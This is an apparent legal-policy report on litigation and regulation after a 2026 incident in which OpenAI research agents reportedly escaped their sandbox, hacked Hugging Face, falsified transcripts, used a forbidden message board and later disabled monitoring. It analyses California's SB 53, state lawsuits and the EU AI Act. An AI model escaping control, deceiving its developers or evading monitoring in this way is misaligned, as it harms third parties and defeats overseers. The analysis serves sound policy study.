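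California may be able to get an injunction against OpenAI before trial. Under the state Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a public body seeks an interim injunction under a law that provides for one, and will probably win its case, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. An appeals court followed this rule in October 2020, when it upheld an interim order for Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors, a practice at the core of their business. The state and three cities had sued the companies under the Unfair Competition Law and other laws. Two weeks after the ruling, before the order took effect, voters approved an exemption that the companies had paid to promote. A company with enough money may therefore be able to get the law changed before it has to comply with such an order.

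California has also asked for disgorgement, which means giving up profits made through the alleged misconduct. Private plaintiffs can't get this under the Unfair Competition Law, but a statute in force since 2024 allows the attorney general to ask for it. It is hard to work out how much profit a leaky sandbox produced. The state could try to measure what OpenAI saved by not building a better one, or what it gained by finishing its tests sooner. If skipping precautions brought a model to market early and earned OpenAI an extra $100 million, disgorgement would cost the company 250 times as much as the $400,000 penalty. But the state would have to prove that skipping precautions caused the early launch, and the two sides would argue about which costs to subtract.

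The title of California's complaint lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". Damages aren't an equitable remedy, so NPR's report that California wants "monetary damages" is probably loosely worded. Abatement can still involve a lot of money. In the lead paint case, the trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. The appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the case began. A similar order might require OpenAI to pay for checking and repairing the systems its agents had entered.

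### Florida's case and the August letter

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data without parental oversight. The case did not initially involve escaped agents. Action News Jax reported OpenAI's response that its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in two shootings mentioned in the complaint to seek real-world support.

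Florida's ten counts cover more areas of law than California's two claims. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two each of negligence and product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida's maximum civil penalty is $10,000 per violation, four times California's, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has threatened penalties in the billions. Reaching $1 billion would take 100,000 violations at the maximum penalty, which is conceivable because the chatbot has millions of users in Florida.

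Florida has also sued Sam Altman personally, while California has named no individual so far. Florida alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and that he approved the deceptive conduct. The threat of paying out of their own pockets might influence executives more than any penalty on the company. But to win that part of the case, Florida has to prove what Altman personally did, and showing that he was in charge isn't enough.

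Florida's nuisance claim is weaker than California's because it is about a product, so the Oklahoma court's objections apply to it much more directly. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the approach unusual. In 2001 a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance claim against gun manufacturers, which the court saw as an attempt to regulate guns through litigation. Florida's best reply is that OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it overnight, whereas a gun company can't alter a gun it has already sold.

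Florida originally wanted changes to the product. For example, OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* mentions an order to stop collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Florida asked for a halt to OpenAI's development of models without independent oversight. This goes further than California's request because it would affect all development, not just the security of tests. It is less drastic than the freeze the four advocacy groups want, since OpenAI could continue development under independent oversight.

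OpenAI has two good objections to Florida's request. First, an injunction should address the wrong in the case, and a complaint about what ChatGPT told its users is a weak basis for stopping research on other models. Second, the court's authority is doubtful. Florida's complaint relies largely on OpenAI's business with users in the state, and American courts generally require a connection between such business and the claim. Tests that OpenAI runs elsewhere on unreleased models have no obvious connection to subscribers in Florida. Florida could argue that an escaped agent can reach a computer in Tampa as easily as one in San Francisco, but its argument would be stronger if an escaped agent had already reached a computer in the state.

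OpenAI might also argue that it now has independent oversight, because it arranged for four outside organisations to assess its models in November. Florida could object that OpenAI decides much of what those organisations may see. A useful order would therefore have to define "independent", for instance by letting the court choose the overseer.

Florida had made a related demand in August together with 14 other states. Their attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that the July attack might have violated state and federal laws on consumer protection and data privacy. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely. The letter can't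 compel OpenAI to comply. It would also have OpenAI prove that the testing was safe, whereas in court the states would have to prove that it was unsafe.

Five of the states behind the letter (Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska) sued OpenAI on 14 October, alongside Arizona, Arkansas and West Virginia, but over the harm ChatGPT allegedly does to children and vulnerable adults. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states filed separately but share the same counsel and long passages of text, and many of their claims echo those that Meta settled in August. A state attorney general can easily find residents who use ChatGPT and a consumer law that covers them, but would find it much harder to identify a resident injured by an escaped research agent. This may be why only California sued over the testing.

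As of early December, no court is known to have ruled in California's or Florida's case. The Meta settlement suggests that either case could end without a judgment. If OpenAI settled with California by accepting rules for its test environments, those rules would bind it like any other court-approved agreement, but the settlement would not decide whether unsafe AI testing is a public nuisance, leaving that question open for the next lab.

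## California's frontier AI law and the safety plans labs write for themselves

California already had a law aimed at companies that build the most capable AI models when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) doesn't mention that law among the claims it describes.

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and lets the state penalise them for not following it. It also covers models that a lab uses only for its own research. Yet state officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

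### Who has to comply, and with what

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained a "frontier model" or started to. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, sets the line at more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the duties apply only to large developers. A large developer must:

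- write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights and its handling of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of that internal risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses;
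- report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- publish a report on each new model when it releases it, with a summary of the risk assessments;
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

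SB 53 penalties depend on the seriousness of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue for them. That maximum is 400 times the $2,500 available under the Unfair Competition Law. But a court can count thousands of misleading advertisements as separate violations, while a violation of SB 53 is likely to be one missing report or one broken commitment. Even for the smallest company that qualifies as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, so SB 53 has no fine for a smaller company that fails to report an incident.

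The clause doesn't mention injunctions either. The attorney general could probably get one by suing under the Unfair Competition Law and "borrowing" the SB 53 violation as the basis for the suit. Advocacy groups might try the same, because SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its penalties but leaves other legal remedies in place. A lab would argue that lawmakers meant to leave all enforcement to the state.

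### The lab writes the standard and the state enforces it

The legislature left the content of the framework mostly to the companies. A lab has to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, but the law doesn't specify how secure a sandbox must be or which capabilities are too dangerous to test. Once a lab publishes its framework, it has to follow it.

Suppose a lab's framework says it runs hacking tests only on machines with no internet connection, and a team connects one to save time. Before 2026, outsiders could do little unless the test hurt someone or the promise had misled customers or investors. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty by proving that the lab made the commitment and broke it, without having to identify a victim or show what the engineers knew.

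A broken commitment might also help a victim in a negligence case. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute and the violation harmed someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way the statute was meant to prevent. SB 53 requires labs to comply with their frameworks, so a lab that violates its framework also violates a statute. Courts usually treat company rules only as evidence, so applying the presumption would be a considerable change. A lab would reply that SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, so a victim of an ordinary break-in can't use the presumption.

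The main argument for letting labs write the standard is that nobody else knows enough to write a good one. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer (lead writer), Ziosi and 11 others, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the missing evidence by making companies disclose their practices and letting the state check them. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favours the same approach on free-market grounds, because disclosure leaves more room for experiment than fixed technical rules or advance approvals do.

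There are good reasons to let labs write their own safety plans. If the legislature had written a detailed rule on sandboxes in 2025, it would probably have focused on keeping out human hackers and might not have covered agents that break out through an internal software server. A lab can change its framework in an afternoon when its models find a new way around it.

SB 53 lets a lab weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's old pledge to pause training had been part of a framework under the law, the company could still have withdrawn it by explaining why. The state could then have penalised only violations of the pledge from before the change.

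A lab may also avoid liability through vague wording, because it can argue for years about whether it broke a promise to run tests "in appropriately secured environments". The attorney general could object that a framework with nothing definite about internal use isn't a "compliant document". That argument is worth trying against OpenAI, whose framework for complying with the law, as its critics noted, mostly concerns external deployment. Still, a company can describe its approach truthfully without committing to much.

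The state would also have to find out that a lab had broken its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. The law requires a framework to describe how the lab uses outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

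An outside check can find problems that a lab has missed. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR, with Anthropic's agreement, spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Cal OES can't order a similar exercise under SB 53, and a company with something to hide is less likely to volunteer for one.

### What the state learns about internal research

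SB 53 requires a lab's framework to cover the risk that a model will get around the lab's oversight. The lab also has to review its precautions before it uses a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper compared American and European rules on internal deployment and found SB 53 and New York's similar law the most explicit. They also found gaps that matter a great deal for automated research.

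The law doesn't define "extensively". A lab could say that a model running thousands of experiments is still under development, and so put off the review until the model is already part of its daily work. Labs must also publish reports on new models, but only when they make a model available to others, and lending one to an outside evaluator doesn't trigger a report. OpenAI might therefore never have had to publish anything about the research model behind most of the July attack.

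Internal models also change quickly. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a lab assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily throughout February while adding new tools and permissions. By March it may be able to do things that nobody assessed. Yet each change can be too small to require a new disclosure under the criteria that the law lets the lab choose.

The quarterly summaries could help, but SB 53 doesn't specify their contents. It only requires a lab to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" it has made, so the state will learn little from a lab whose framework provides for few assessments. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs disclose information in four areas: what their internal models can do, what the labs use them for, which safeguards apply, and who may approve or forbid a use. Answers to two of their questions would be especially useful to someone judging an escape: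 whether agents usually run without human direction for minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Besides helping competitors, such answers could reveal a lab's safeguards to a model that might try to evade them. The California summaries largely avoid this problem because they are confidential. Cal OES must restrict them to staff who need to see them, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them. But this means outside researchers can't check the summaries against what they know, and Cal OES gets no underlying test data to check them with.

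### Employees who report a danger

With so little inspection, the law depends heavily on people who work at the labs to report problems. A lab may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The company must also send monthly updates to anyone who reports through its anonymous channel.

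These protections are strong but cover few employees. A covered employee is someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The security staff who responded to OpenAI's alerts in June would probably qualify, but an engineer who builds training software and notices that an agent has left its sandbox might not.

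That engineer has some protection. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It would protect an engineer who reported that the company was lying about its framework, but it might not protect one who reported a frightening experiment that broke no rule. The biggest risks of a new technology may well come from such experiments.

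### Whether OpenAI had to report the July attack

The duty to report depends partly on how SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk. The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it.

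The agents' conduct in July fits this definition well, since they evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack that nobody was directing, but the harm was far too small to qualify. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and even the $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for, which was not an estimate of its losses, is only a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. SB 53 counts intangible property, so Hugging Face wouldn't face quite the same argument about whether data is property as it would in a negligence case. But the law excludes lost equity value, so a victim can't count a fall in its share price toward the threshold.

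A "critical safety incident" is any of the four events in the table.

| Event | The July attack | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, resulting in death or bodily injury | Agents copied code and data, with no known injuries | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | The harm was far below the threshold | Almost certainly not |
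| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, with no known injuries | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified some transcripts and used a forbidden message board | Arguable |

The more natural reading of the law is that a catastrophic risk comes true only when the disaster happens. Someone could argue that part of the risk came true when a hacking model ran in a weak sandbox, since that might foreseeably have led to a billion-dollar disaster. But under that broader reading, labs would have to report many minor incidents that might have become serious, and the legislature could have required that in plainer words.

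The deception clause is the only one under which OpenAI might have had to report, because it doesn't require any harm. Its exception for evaluations is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported. The article said the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to see whether agents could break into test programs, so if they also deceived OpenAI along the way, the exception probably doesn't apply.

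The state would still have to show two things, and a court could rule either way. The first is that the agents meant to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The falsified transcripts are the best evidence of this, but the outside reviewers found falsification only on a small scale, and some of the agents may have been trying more to raise their scores than to avoid monitoring. The second is materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI has made that easier to show by calling the attack a "warning shot" and writing that capable agents can now "work around technical controls", in statements quoted by the Los Angeles Times.

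Cal OES took a firmer view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the office's homeland security division, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their detailed findings, including those on the transcripts. An office spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address the deception clause.

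If that clause applied, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July when it traced the attack to its own agents, a report was due by 4 August. By then OpenAI had publicly admitted its part, so the report would mainly have given the state more details. An earlier report on the warning signs that OpenAI staff saw in late May would have been much more useful. If the law had required one within 15 days, the state would have known about them by mid-June, about a month before the attack.

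OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring may fit the deception clause better, because those agents were working inside the company and an evaluation exception would not obviously apply. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported this to Cal OES, because the reports are confidential. From January 2027 the office must publish annual figures, but only anonymized and aggregated ones.

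### Attempts to close the gap

OpenAI asked for a stricter law a month after the attack. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company said SB 53 should require labs to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that this was a reversal, because the company had opposed the law.

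The proposal would cover the July attack, and because it says "could," it would apply even if nobody had been injured. But the passage Engadget quotes is about monitoring, not reporting. A lab that monitored its agents closely could see one break into someone else's server and still have no duty to tell the state, unless lawmakers also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

Fortune (2026) reported an expert's suspicion that tougher rules would benefit OpenAI by hindering competitors and helping it look responsible after the attack. Both may be true, but that wouldn't make the proposal bad. A monitoring duty would cost a small lab proportionally more, which is a reason to keep the $500 million revenue threshold.

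The law's review process won't fix the problem. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which all concern who is covered. The definition of a critical safety incident isn't part of this review, so the legislature would have to take it up without being prompted.

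State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes the July attack would have fallen under his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required annual third-party audits and a way to shut a model down. An audit might have exposed the poor sandbox before July, but only if the auditors had looked at test environments as well as finished models. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the tech industry, and that its liability provisions were among the concessions.

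### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides.

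According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with a high cyber risk, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI answered that it had to apply the extra safeguards only when a high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and its experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

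The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't be sure the new one lacked autonomy. OpenAI had admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project also argued that a company that finds its own rules unclear should clarify them before it releases the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording wasn't ambiguous at all.

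The dispute shows how much depends on who interprets a framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would count against OpenAI. But when a law imposes penalties, courts tend to resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favor. Either approach is plausible for a framework, because the company writes it and a law with penalties enforces it. No court is known to have chosen between them.

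OpenAI might have violated SB 53 even if it honestly believed its reading. The law makes a good-faith exception for misleading statements but not for failing to follow a framework. At most, good faith would make the violation less serious and the penalty smaller. The clarification also raises the question of whether a lab changes its framework when it reinterprets an awkward commitment on the day it releases a model. If so, SB 53 would require the lab to publish the changed framework and a justification.

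The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action over the release had become public by early December. Anyone making a similar accusation today would first have to show that OpenAI had broken the narrower framework it published in May, since SB 53 may not cover commitments found only in the older one.

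### Other states and protection for audited labs

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. In the version that Kwon and Casper examined in January 2026, it also requires a published framework and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Labs have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days, but this deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. Large developers must register with the state and renew every two years, so officials know whom they are regulating. California has no such register. However, the New York law has no whistleblower protection of its own and applies only to models with some connection to the state.

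Audits could supply some of the verification that California lacks, and Illinois has followed California with an audit law, SB 315. But passing an audit doesn't by itself protect a lab from liability unless a law expressly says so. Under general American tort law, obeying a safety statute is evidence of care but not a complete defence, because the legislature may have set only a minimum.

SB 53 doesn't give labs immunity from other legal claims. Its duties add to those under other laws and don't limit anyone's existing rights or remedies, so a lab that files every summary on time can still lose a negligence case over a test those summaries cover. The parts of the RAISE Act that Kwon and Casper describe contain no immunity either.

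California's SB 813 is the bill that came closest to shielding AI developers from liability. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify developers, and given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. In a case like Hugging Face's, certification might have ended the negligence claim before a jury heard anything about the sandbox.

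Supporters of this idea argue that labs will accept strict outside standards in exchange for legal certainty, and that specialists judge AI safety better than juries do. But the certifying organisations would compete for the labs' business, which would give them a reason to be lenient. A certificate also describes a lab's practices on the day of inspection, while a model can change every week. It would be safer to treat a certificate as strong evidence that the lab took care, but evidence that a victim could still rebut.

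AB 1405, which Bauer-Kahan introduced in the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. It offered audited companies no protection from lawsuits, though a register of reputable auditors would make an audit more convincing as evidence.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could displace all of these laws. SB 53 itself provides that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

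An executive order can't repeal a state law. Overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that it conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. As of September 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local. In November, Ziosi and her co-authors were still advising California on how to implement SB 53, and they hoped the law's results would inform federal policy. By then, two of them had moved to Cal OES and Anthropic, so the report doesn't come entirely from outsiders.

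SB 53 also lets a lab follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent and Cal OES has designated it. The lab would not have to report the same incident twice, but California could still penalise it for ignoring the federal rule.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025, would go further than SB 53 by letting the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that the bill forbids a company to release a model without complying but has no comparable sanction for a model the company never releases. Officials would also need to know that such a model existed before they could ask for it, so a company could run one for years without their finding out.

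ARI worries about the opposite outcome, in which Congress copies SB 53 and bars states from doing more. Even Newsom, who signed SB 53, said it "does a little, not enough". If Congress also copied SB 53's definitions, an attack like the one in July would probably escape mandatory reporting nationwide, and California could no longer fix this on its own.

The effect of a federal override on the lawsuits would also depend on its wording. If it overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, it would remove SB 53 but leave negligence, nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, which apply to every business. If it overrode any state rule that affects how companies develop AI, OpenAI would have a new argument for dismissing California's case.

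## European law and models used only inside a lab

Unlike California's frontier AI law, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't explicitly mention internal use, so whether it covers a model that a lab keeps for its own research depends on a few definitions. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal use, but he calls this an open question. A lab that breaks the Act's rules on the most powerful models risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the fine would not compensate a company that the lab's AI agents had hacked.

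### Models, systems and the two triggers

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do something. Article 2(1), which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces, applies the Act to companies that place a system on the EU market or put it into service there. The Act applies to companies with a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, only when they place the model on the EU market.

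"Putting into service" covers internal use fairly easily. Article 3(11) defines it as supplying a system for first use by a customer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A lab that gives an internal coding agent to its staff in Paris puts it into service. The Act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses a system in their work, and to companies elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign lab that runs a research agent abroad and shares the results with its European staff.

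If an agent runs on American servers for American researchers and its results stay in the United States, the lab is probably outside the EU AI Act. That wouldn't obviously change if the agent broke into a server in Frankfurt, because the server's owner would not be using the agent's output in any normal sense.

Even when a research agent counts as a system in service, the Act imposes few duties. Most of its requirements for systems cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and AI research isn't on the list. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act, including by delaying the high-risk rules. The duties to assess severe risks and report accidents apply instead to general-purpose models, so whether they reach models used only inside a lab depends mainly on whether a lab can place a model on the market without offering it to anyone.

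### Can an unsold model be on the market?

In ordinary language, a model used only inside a lab has not been "placed on the market", and this is the best argument that the EU AI Act doesn't cover it. The legislators used "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models in the same sentence, which looks deliberate. Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. A lab could argue that a model it never sells stays in that stage permanently.

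One of Pistillo's three replies is to read "market" broadly. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. A 2023 EU regulation on deforestation uses a similar phrase, which covers use in a trader's own business. Pistillo also notes that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. But he concedes that this reading strains the natural meaning and leaves little difference between the two triggers. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

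He finds a reply based on recital 97 more persuasive. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law.) It works in four steps:

1. A lab connects its model to tools and data, which creates an AI system.
2. It gives the system to staff in the EU, and so puts it into service.
3. Recital 97 provides that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
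4. The duties on general-purpose models then apply.

A model without tools can't do much research, so few useful internal models would escape this reasoning.

His last reply is that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a narrow, fairly harmless system inside a lab but not the lab's most capable general-purpose model. That may be less odd than it sounds because, as he acknowledges, the duties on general-purpose models are in some ways a lighter version of those on systems.

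The second reply is vulnerable because it depends on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital can help to interpret a legal rule but can't itself be one. Pistillo cites the case to support his use of recital 97. But elsewhere in the chapter he rejects a generous reading of recital 109 because a recital can't depart from the articles. A lab would use the same principle to argue that a recital can't make a private tool count as "placed on the market". He could answer that recital 97 only clarifies what that phrase means.

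Recital 97 also states that the duties on models should not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights aren't affected. A lab could argue that agents aren't essential because its human researchers could still build the next model without them. That argument gets weaker as automation increases. Anthropic says it already relies on Claude for most of its research work, so it would have to explain how it could keep releasing models on schedule without that help.

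The recital then adds that models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This is very helpful to a regulator, since a lab's best research model will almost certainly be in that category. But recitals are not legally binding, and the word "relevant" leaves room to argue about which obligations apply.

Kwon and Casper also think that most general-purpose models in operational use inside a lab would be covered through recital 97. This seems the better reading for a model that staff in the EU use with tools, but a court would have good grounds to disagree if it preferred the plain words of Article 2. Apollo Research also acknowledged uncertainty about general-purpose models when it summarised an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis.

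### The exemptions for research

A lab might expect the EU AI Act's research exemptions to protect it. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system, whatever its purpose, before the company markets it or puts it into service.

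The Act doesn't define scientific research, but recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research and keeps other systems used for research within the Act. To distinguish the two, Pistillo uses the scale and purpose of the research, criteria taken from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats developing a product or scaling up its production separately.

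By these criteria, training a "model organism" counts as science. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study the flaw safely. Research into a network's internal computations would usually count as science too. Finding a way to get more computation out of the chips that train commercial models would be product-oriented.

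The comparison with chemicals isn't perfect, and Pistillo raises two of the problems himself. Science can be done on a huge scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, where the paper announcing the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors. EU data protection law also describes scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and a lab would prefer that description. The purpose test is also hard to apply, because a purely scientific result can become the basis of the next product. But the exemption requires science to be the *sole* purpose, and a company that makes its money selling models will struggle to show that this is true of an agent that helps build them.

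Article 2(8) of the AI Act probably exempts much of the work of training and testing a model before anyone uses it, though it isn't clear exactly which activities count. Pistillo reads the exemption for a system as ending when the lab's own staff start using it. The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. An agent's accidental escape onto the internet doesn't fit that definition. Exempt research must still comply with other EU law, including data protection law.

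### Three models a lab might use

Suppose a lab trains a research model it will never release and gives it to 20 engineers in Paris, who use it to write training code. Under Pistillo's reading, the lab has put a system into service in the EU and so placed the model on the market. Article 2(6) doesn't exempt the model, because the code is for commercial models, and Article 2(8) stopped applying when the engineers started work. The lab's best defence is that nothing was ever on a market. If the lab had run the model only in hacking tests, Article 2(8) would probably exempt those tests, and an escape by the model might not violate the AI Act.

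The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was between these two cases. A few OpenAI staff used it, but it isn't publicly known whether any of them were in the EU.

A lab's engineers may use an early version of a model for months before the lab sells the finished one. OpenAI had GPT-4 available inside the company for six months before its release. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, so the lab can't ignore what the early version did. The lab also has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the conditions for systemic risk, or of learning that it will meet them, which could be during training.

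If the early version escapes in the third month and the lab cancels the release, the lab could argue that it never placed a model on the market and that the duties never applied. If that argument succeeded, the rules for dangerous models would not cover a model that was too dangerous to sell. Recital 97 would prevent this if staff in the EU had already used the model as part of a system.

The law applies most clearly to a model that a lab already sells in the EU and also uses for its own research, because that model is on the market and wasn't built solely for science. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, would be an example if OpenAI was selling it in the EU by then. OpenAI could argue that a copy with weaker safeguards was a different model. That argument would be unconvincing if OpenAI had only switched off external filters, but more plausible if it had retrained the model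 to stop refusing requests.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the top category once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Under Article 55, its provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those from development;
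- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

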